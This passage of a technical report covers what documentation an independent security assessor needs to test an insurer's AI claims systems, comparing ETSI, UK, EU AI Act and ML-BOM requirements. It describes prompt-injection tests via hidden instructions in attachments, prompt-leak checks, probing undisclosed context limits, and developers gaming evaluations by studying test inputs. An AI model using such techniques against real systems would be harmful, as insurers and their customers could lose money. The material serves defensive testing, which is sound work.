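Provision 5.2.4-1 names operators and data custodians as recipients of the design documentation. ETSI's list of stakeholders also includes end-users and people or systems that the AI affects indirectly, but not independent testers. So although the standard recommends hiring independent testers, it doesn't give them a right to the documents they need.

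An assessor working for the insurer can get the insurer's own documents, but getting information from the model provider is harder. The insurer can cite ETSI's requirement that operators test "with support from Developers", but ETSI does not define support, so the provider could answer a few questions and refuse to reveal which filters it uses.

Provision 5.3.1-2 is firmer and requires outside developers to give operators all the information they need to guide users on managing, integrating and configuring the system. This could include sampling settings, but because the information is meant to help people use the system, a developer might leave out details that matter only for an attack.

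Under provision 5.2.3-2, an operator can choose a poorly documented model, but it shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it.

### From the UK Code to the European Standard

Much of this wording comes from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025. Its provisions on inventories, documentation and independent testing are almost identical to ETSI's.

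ETSI (2025) turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April and adopted the European Standard in December. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. An insurer with offices in London and Paris can therefore use largely the same documentation for the Code and the European Standard.

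The UK government promised to update its Code to match ETSI's text. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a news item from the British technology trade association techUK, reported in January 2026 that the update would come soon. In May 2026, the government's web page for the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no change since publication.

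### What the implementation guides add

The government also commissioned a guide with practical examples from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, describes four kinds of organisation and how each might follow the Code. ETSI (2025) published its own version, TR 104 128, in May. Two of its scenarios resemble the insurer's systems:

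| Subject | Chatbot built on a rented model | Fraud detector built on an openly available model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Chatbot versions, datasets, software libraries, programming interfaces, search components | Model versions and sources, training data, retraining, software libraries |
| Design record | How the developer collects user feedback and uses it in updates | Choice of features and architecture, test results, retraining schedule |
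| Security information | Prompts, data that the chatbot searches, safeguards, failure scenarios | Similar information for training and test data, plus model cards |
| Change log | Prompt changes and settings for the connection to the model | Changes to the model's parameters and weights |
| Independent testing | Accredited outside testers, who include OWASP's main risks for language models | The same, plus relevant items from OWASP's wider AI guidance |

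ETSI suggests that each log entry give the date, the user's ID and a description of the change. The chatbot's developer should also set up an alert for edits to important prompts that act as guardrails. If the insurer did this, a staff member who deleted the €1,000 approval limit would trigger an alert.

These examples are much closer to what an assessor needs than the standard's general wording, particularly for prompts and searchable documents. But they are only suggestions, and they leave gaps. For instance, ETSI suggests that the developer of the fraud detector should log preprocessing steps to trace problems in the training data. Such a log might not describe how the deployed system prepares a new claim.

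ETSI proposes replacing explicit results with broad risk levels to stop outsiders from working out the fraud model's logic. This could make testing harder, so a developer who follows the advice should still give the assessor the underlying scores.

Another example, from ETSI, shows what a company may have to do when a model lacks documentation. A software company finds a fraud model on a public website that produces fewer false alarms than any alternative. The model has no model card, and its developer cannot provide more details. The company may use the model if it documents its reasons and manages the risks. The suggested measures include attack tests, a gradual launch on low-risk cases, and a contract with former members of the model's development team to help with testing, which would mean paying for facts that the original developer could have written down.

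### Why compliance is still hard to check

EN 304 223 refers readers to another document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. In January 2026, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Sotiropoulos left methods for verifying compliance out of his guide because standards bodies have their own process for writing them, although he says the guide can inform a test plan.

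Without an agreed method, assessors may interpret the same provision differently. One might accept a list of connected systems as a "comprehensive inventory", while another might also expect the credentials and permissions for each connection.

In January 2026, ETSI published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment as AI systems change (ETSI, 2026). It covers quality, safety, security and other subjects, and does not replace TS 104 216. ETSI has also announced TR 104 159, which will apply EN 304 223 to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its announced topics include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so it may not fill the gaps on seeds and formats.

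### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law, and its annexes list what developers must document. Annex IV covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Annexes XI and XII cover general-purpose models, which other firms can build into many products.

| Subject | Annex IV: high-risk systems | Annex XI: general-purpose models | Annex XII: information for firms that build on those models |
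|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | How the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems | Technical means needed to integrate the model | How the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the technical means needed to integrate it |
| Architecture | How software components feed into each other | Model architecture and number of parameters | Model architecture and number of parameters |
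| Formats | Input data specifications, as appropriate, and the expected output | Type and format of inputs and outputs | The same, plus their maximum size |
| Main readers | National authorities and, where involved, notified bodies that check compliance | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Firms that integrate the model |

For the most powerful general-purpose models, Annex XI also requires a description of how the software components fit together, where applicable. For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires test logs, signed test reports, and details of the hardware and software versions.

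These requirements demand more detail about formats than EN 304 223 does, but a developer could still answer them too briefly for a security test. For example, "JPEG photographs" describes an input format but omits the decoder, resizing method and colour order. None of the three annexes lists the system prompt by name.

The insurer probably does not need an Annex IV file for either of its claims systems, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of car claims. Annex XII is more useful because it entitles the insurer to information about the language model it rents, including how much text the model accepts. The insurer can pass this information to its assessor if its contract with the provider allows.

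The Act gives a privately hired assessor no general right to see these files. A firm that buys a high-risk system receives instructions for use instead of the whole technical file. These instructions include input specifications where appropriate. Authorities can demand much more, but must protect confidential information. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

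For many high-risk systems, the developer can check its own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the file before the system goes on sale. The AI Act also relies partly on assessment procedures from other EU product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that the resulting risk classification does not adequately consider risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems.

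### Which dates now apply

The original timetable would have applied most high-risk requirements from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates:

| What the requirements cover | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Annexes XI and XII | 2 August 2025 |
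| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Assessors should check the date of any guidance they use. For example, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote its guide to conformity assessment before the EU approved the Omnibus, and promised to update it afterwards. The guide is not legally binding. AESIA offers it while firms wait for harmonised standards, which will give them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

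### What outside evaluators receive under the EU Code of Practice

Model developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause serious harm on a large scale because of how powerful they are. The code is the only document described here that specifically commits developers who sign it to giving outside testers both access and information.

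Developers who sign this chapter agree to give evaluators adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw outputs and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to share relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results, and to provide enough time, computing power and engineering support.

Signatories also may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This rule makes it harder for signatories to fix only the cases in the test.

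The commitment lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early. The phrase "as appropriate" also leaves room for disagreement about what to share.

The Code asks for reproducible evaluations, but its access terms do not mention seeds. The terms cover systemic risks, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, not whether a dishonest claimant can trick an insurer. An insurer's assessor can use them as a template for a contract, but cannot rely on them to demand information from the model provider.

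### What model cards leave out

Many developers already publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model, its intended uses and its performance. ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (TR 104 119, 2025) compares model cards and similar schemes with the AI Act's requirements. It identifies gaps and uses them to argue for a harmonised approach.

ETSI groups the schemes by subject. Datasheets describe datasets, model cards describe models, and FactSheets and system cards describe whole systems. A developer could therefore complete a datasheet and a model card without explaining how the model connects to anything else.

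*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) originally proposed a card with nine sections, covering subjects such as intended use, performance measures, training data and ethical considerations. None is devoted to connected systems, prompts or seeds, and preprocessing is covered as part of the description of the evaluation data. A card for an insurer's photo classifier might therefore correctly explain how the developer cropped its benchmark images, even though the insurer's upload form prepares photographs differently.

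Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to help people judge whether a model suits their needs, especially how well it works for different groups of people. They reasonably left out security details for that purpose, so even a complete model card can be a poor basis for a security test.

ETSI describes the documentation needs of six groups, including developers, customers, authorities and "AI partners". In the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, AI partners include evaluators and auditors. If ETSI uses the term the same way, its documentation guidelines, unlike EN 304 223, include independent assessors among their intended readers.

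### How the documents compare

In this table, "required" means required of anyone the law covers or anyone who adopts the voluntary document. "Environment" means the software, hardware and settings the component runs with, including those of a test copy. The entries for ETSI's implementation guide refer to its examples on inventories, documentation and testing.

| Document | Interfaces | Formats | Seeds | Prompts | Environment |
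|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 and the UK Code | Required, in the asset inventory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required in the audit trail; change log recommended | Recommended, as a log of configuration changes |
| ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128 | Recommended | Not mentioned, apart from preprocessing of training data | Not mentioned | Recommended | Recommended, for hardware and system configuration |
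| AI Act, Annex IV | Required | Required, as appropriate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, for hardware and software versions |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Required, for integration | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, for the infrastructure needed to integrate the model |
| AI Act, Annex XII | Required | Required, including maximum size | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, for relevant software versions |
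| EU Code of Practice, terms for evaluators | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, as appropriate | Not mentioned, though evaluations have to be reproducible |
| Original model card | Not mentioned | Recommended, for preprocessing of evaluation data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

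## What does a sufficient documentation file contain, and how is it checked?

No standard or law described above asks for every fact a security assessor needs, so the developer and the assessor have to agree on a list. A documentation file is sufficient if the assessor can use it to set up the system, run every planned test and explain what the results apply to. For the insurer's claims system, it could have seven entries:

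| Entry | Photo classifier | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Claimants upload photographs; the grade goes into the claim file | Data-flow diagram and interface table, attached |
| Formats | JPEG up to 10 MB, other types rejected; Pillow decodes and resizes to 224 × 224, bilinear with anti-aliasing; red, green, blue; scaled to 0–1, then normalised; returns one grade | First 4,000 tokens of each email, plus extracted text from attachments; returns text or a payment request with claim number, payee and amount |
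| Seed behaviour | No random draws | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.99, no fixed seed; a standard test email led to a referral in 45 of 50 runs |
| Initialisation prompt | None | Full text of every part, in order and with roles; chat template; guard model's instructions; history of changes |
| Serving configuration | Hash of the weights, library versions, GPU type, 32-bit precision | Both providers, with the model version, length limits and filters at each |
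| Test-environment limits | No outside connections | Model interface live; email and payments simulated; everything else blocked; a named person can stop the test |
| Known weaknesses | Poor accuracy on night photographs; nobody has tried image-scaling attacks | Only the system prompt enforces the €1,000 approval limit; the search account can read every policy |

An entry belongs in the file only if a test depends on it. ETSI includes conciseness and minimalism among the qualities of good documentation, alongside correctness and consistency. Each of the seven entries makes at least one test possible, but the insurer can't supply all of them alone:

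| Entry | A test it makes possible | Who supplies it when another company provides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Follow a hidden instruction from an attached document to the payment service | Insurer |
| Formats | Attack the classifier with the right pixel budget; place an instruction where the assistant will read it | Insurer for its own software; provider for the tokeniser and maximum length |
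| Seed behaviour | Work out how many runs a test needs | Insurer for the settings it sends; provider for the defaults and any seed setting |
| Initialisation prompt | Recognise a genuine leak; try cases that the written rules miss | Insurer for its own text; provider for the template and any text it adds |
| Serving configuration | Reproduce a finding on the same system | Provider for the model version, precision and filters; insurer for which provider answered |
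| Test-environment limits | Try attacks that would otherwise move money or send email | Whoever runs the environment |
| Known weaknesses | Check past fixes and concentrate on untested parts | Both |

The division changes if the insurer runs the model itself. In *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), the security assessment firm Schellman has clients state whether they use a provider's interface, host a model themselves or have trained one further. An insurer that hosts an open-weight model can supply the template, precision and hash without asking anyone. If it has also fine-tuned the model, the assessor needs information about the training data, which Schellman advises testers to evaluate.

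### Which entries already exist as files

Developers already keep some of this information in files that programs can read:

| File | What it records | What the assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| API schema | Fields and data types that a service accepts and returns | Who can influence each field, and which values need approval |
| ONNX model file | Data type and shape of each input and output; the model's calculations | Any preprocessing outside the model |
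| Tokeniser files | How text becomes tokens | How the product cleans or cuts the text first |
| `config.json` | Settings of the model's architecture | Changes by the host, such as lower precision |
| `generation_config.json` | Suggested sampling settings | The settings that the product sends |
| Chat template file | Markers, roles and the order of messages | The text that the product inserts |

The schema comes from the service's developer. The other files often come with a model that anyone can download, but a firm that rents a model through an interface may get only the schema. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, describes most of the other files.

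The closest thing to a signature for the insurer's classifier is in ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks. The signature might specify an input of 3 × 224 × 224 decimal numbers, but not the order of the colours or the scale of the pixel values.

A machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) brings such facts together in one inventory. Like an ingredient list, it names the models, datasets and software in a system. CycloneDX is a widely used format for these inventories, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines its version 1.7. Part of the insurer's entry for the classifier might look like this:

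```
"type": "machine-learning-model",
"name": "damage-grader",
"version": "3.2",
"modelCard": {
  "modelParameters": {
    "task": "classification",
    "inputs":  [{ "format": "image/jpeg" }],
    "outputs": [{ "format": "string" }]
  }
}
```

The input and output fields hold only data types, a limit that OWASP CycloneDX acknowledges and plans to remove. They have no standard place for the resizing method or normalisation values. In OWASP CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, an example text-to-speech model has the input "string" and the output "audio/aac", which do not tell an assessor the maximum text length or the sampling rate. The example also includes a plain-text warning that the model struggles with highly ambiguous phrases. A person could design a test from this warning, but a program could not easily do so.

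Developers can add their own named properties to a CycloneDX file. The insurer could record its temperature setting this way, but another company's software might not be able to interpret the property. A name can also leave out important details. The guide's example for the language model Qwen-7B records its chat template as "ChatML", a common format. A single missing marker broke most tool calls in vLLM's copy of Kimi K2, and a template's name would not show that a marker was missing. The insurer should therefore list the template file itself as a component, as the guide recommends.

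SPDX is another format for bills of materials. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that exports the same model record in either CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0. The record covers provenance, licence, architecture, inputs and outputs, training and risk, but none of those headings obviously covers a system prompt.

CycloneDX 2.0 could fill some of the gaps. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* announces it for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version will be able to record data flows, trust boundaries and design assumptions. It will also record which tools an AI agent may call and where it needs human approval, separately from what the agent actually does. The insurer could then state in one file that payments above €1,000 need approval, and the assessor could add that the payment service accepts a €5,000 payment without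 approval.

A correctly formatted file can still contain mistakes. In one example in the March guide, Qwen-7B scores 58.2 on a knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score is far outside the interval, apparently because someone centred the interval on the 95% confidence level. With about 14,000 questions, the interval should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. Another example gives a software library's version as 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in another. A program that checked only the format would accept both examples, which are for teaching and are not records of real products.

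The same caution applies to completeness scores. The OWASP GenAI Security Project offers a tool that builds a bill of materials from a model's published information and scores how well the model is documented. The insurer can use the score to see which fields are empty, but the assessor still has to check whether the completed fields are accurate.

### How the file compares with published practice

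Some security firms publish what they want from clients. AppSec Labs gives prerequisites for each of four tests of the infrastructure around an AI feature. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* recommends documents for its 15- and 30-day tests. On the government side, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The insurer's file overlaps with all three:

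| Entry | AppSec Labs, for four infrastructure tests | HackerOne | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Architecture; data flows | Architecture diagrams; links to other systems and tools | Data flows, including outside services |
| Formats | Not listed | Example prompts with expected outputs | Types of input and output, preprocessing, context length |
| Seed behaviour | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
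| Initialisation prompt | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Serving configuration | Model inventory or deployment configuration | Model types and versions | Versions, hashes, software, hardware |
| Test-environment limits | Separate environment with its own provider account and budget | Sandbox, test accounts, few changes, logging | Not listed |
| Known weaknesses | Published security advisories | Known safeguards | Model limitations; links to vulnerability databases |

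None of the three mentions seeds or the initialisation prompt. AppSec Labs' four tests concern the infrastructure, not the conversation, so the firm may ask for prompts elsewhere. A client might answer HackerOne's request for known guardrails by handing over its system prompt, or with just one sentence about a filter.

The G7 list is voluntary, and the G7 says that a bill of materials is not enough by itself. It considered adding an entry for how much a system can decide on its own but left it out, partly because countries may address autonomy differently. For the insurer, that entry would have covered whether the assistant can pay a claim without a person. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

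The insurer can also borrow from these lists. AppSec Labs asks for access to billing data, explicit permission and an agreed spending limit to test whether someone could run up a huge bill. To test data retention, it asks for an account whose conversation the tester can delete, because text that disappears from the screen may remain in a log. HackerOne recommends a dedicated channel for testers' questions, which would also help the insurer's assessor, since no file will cover everything.

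AppSec Labs' layout lists prerequisites for each test, so a client can also see which test it loses by withholding something. If the insurer refuses access to its logs, for example, the assessor can't fully check where conversations end up.

### Checking the file against the system

Before attacking anything, the assessor checks that the file describes the system under test:

1. Confirm that the test environment is isolated.
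2. Compare hashes and versions with those in the file.
3. Run the reference cases, which are inputs supplied with their expected outputs.
4. Freeze the configuration, or log every change.
5. Record each discrepancy as a finding.

The assessor should check isolation first, because even a harmless reference case could send a real email. They should test it themselves rather than rely on the person who configured the network. From the test machine, they can try to reach a server of their own outside the environment, first by name and then by numerical address, in case a filter blocks only one. They can then try to reach a public software registry and, with the insurer's permission, try the test credentials on the live payment service. All these attempts should fail. The permitted connection to the model should work, because otherwise the failures might only mean that the network was down.

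The next check uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different code. The assessor calculates the hash of the classifier's weights on the test server and compares it with the documented one. The insurer should do the same on the production server, since the version that customers use may differ from the test copy.

A model's name can't replace this check, because one name can refer to different files. The OWASP CycloneDX guide describes a Hugging Face collection with four files of the model Qwen3-8B, each storing the weights at a different precision. AppSec Labs also checks whether the software loads a fixed version of a model or fetches whatever currently has that name. If it fetches the model by name, the file could later change and no longer match the hash.

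A bill of materials may describe an earlier stage of the software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group therefore asks authors to record whether they made the bill before or after building the program. The United States cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), proposed the same field for ordinary software, along with component hashes. The agency and its partners published the updated list of fields as *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

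The insurer can hash the prompt's standing instructions, examples, tool descriptions and template separately, because a hash of the assistant's whole context will change every day if it includes today's date. The insurer can't hash the rented model because it doesn't have access to the model file. The G7 group tells authors in this position to enter "unknown". The assessor then has to rely on the version name and any fingerprint that the provider returns.

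### What makes a good reference case

For each of the classifier's reference cases, the insurer should supply the photograph, its grade, the pixel values just before they enter the model, and the scores for every grade, with a small tolerance for rounding. Suppose the assessor's copy uses the wrong image decoder, which changes the grade of one photograph in ten. If the assessor checks only the grades of ten photographs, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten will match and the assessor will miss the mistake. Comparing the pixel values would probably reveal it with the first photograph.

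IMDA gives a similar reason for testing the steps inside a language-model application. An assistant might answer correctly even though its search returned irrelevant documents, so checking only the final answer can miss a fault. For each reference email, the insurer can record the extracted text, the policy passages and the exact tokens that reach the model. Any step without randomness should match the record exactly. A useful reference email would be 4,500 tokens long, with a distinctive phrase at the end. If the documented limit is right, the phrase will not appear in the model's context.

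The reply can vary between runs, so the assessor compares referral rates. According to the file, the standard email led to a referral in 45 of 50 runs. If the assessor gets 42 referrals in 50 runs, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 35 would be much harder to explain by chance, because the gap of 20 percentage points is about 2.5 times its standard error. The cause might be a different temperature or an outdated prompt, and the assessor should find it before starting the attacks.

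Reference cases can also show whether a documented safeguard is running. IMDA suggests testing an application with and without one of its components. The assessor could send an email that the provider's content filter should block, then switch the filter off in the test copy and send it again. If the assistant replies the same way both times, the filter may never have been active.

### Keeping the configuration fixed and recording differences

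The insurer can freeze the classifier, the prompt and its own software for the length of the test. HackerOne recommends keeping system updates and model changes to a minimum. The insurer can't freeze a rented model, though, so the assessor should repeat the reference cases each morning. If the outputs stop matching on the sixth day of a ten-day test, only the results since the fifth day's check are in doubt. Without the daily check, the assessor might have to repeat the whole test.

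When the file and the system differ, the assessor should report it even if no attack has exploited the difference. The insurer's staff use the same file to decide which risks matter, and a correction made quietly during the test would hide the fact that they had been working from wrong information. Typical findings might be:

| In the file | What the assessor observed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
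| Upload form rejects all types except JPEG | It accepts PNG files | Test PNG uploads, including transparent images |
| First 4,000 tokens of an email reach the assistant | Only 3,000 do | Repeat tests whose instruction came later |
| Both providers filter harmful content | The second does not | Report results for each provider separately |
| Test assistant cannot reach the internet | It reached the assessor's outside server | Stop until someone closes the connection |

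Each finding should include the time, the method and the evidence, such as a log. OWASP plans to support this in CycloneDX 2.0, which would let a supplier's claim and an independent auditor's claim appear side by side, each with its author and evidence. The insurer could then correct its entry without erasing the assessor's original observation.

### What to do when an item is missing

The file should distinguish facts the insurer doesn't know from facts that it or its provider refuses to disclose. An unknown fact can itself be a finding. For example, if nobody at the insurer knows the assistant's temperature setting, a software update could change it without anyone noticing.

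The assessor can sometimes infer the missing fact. To find an undisclosed length limit, they can put a code word at different points in a long email and ask the assistant to repeat it. If the limit is below 12,800 tokens, halving the range seven times narrows it to within 100 tokens. The assessor may have to repeat some steps because of random variation, but the method still takes little time. Working out which kinds of hidden text survive an undocumented text extractor could take days. The report should state how the assessor inferred each fact, how certain it is and how much testing time it took.

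If there are only a few plausible answers, the assessor can test each one. The report should then give a separate result for each, because an average could hide the dangerous setting. However, the number of trials grows quickly. Three possible temperatures, two providers and two versions of the prompt make 12 combinations. At 299 trials each, the number needed to detect a 1% success rate, the test would take 3,588 trials.

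When neither approach is practical, the assessor has to limit the report's claims. The same sentence about the insurer's assistant might change as follows:

| What the assessor knows | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Everything needed for the test | "None of 299 attacks led to a fraudulent payment request, so attacks of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence." |
| How the text extractor works, but only by inference | "None of 200 attacks led to a fraudulent payment request, so the limit is 1.5%; two days spent studying the undocumented extractor left no time for the other 99." |
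| Three possible temperatures | "No attack succeeded in 100 trials at 0.3 or in 100 at 0.7, but 4 of 100 succeeded at 1.0, and the insurer does not know which setting it uses." |
| Nothing about the second provider, which refused testing | "None of 299 attacks succeeded with the first provider; the result does not apply during outages, when the second provider takes over." |

The wording matters most to readers who see only the summary. Without the second half of the last sentence, a manager might believe that the insurer had tested the assistant for every day of the year. The assessor should therefore state the limit in the same sentence as the result, and list the missing item among the findings so that the insurer can ask its provider for it before the next test.
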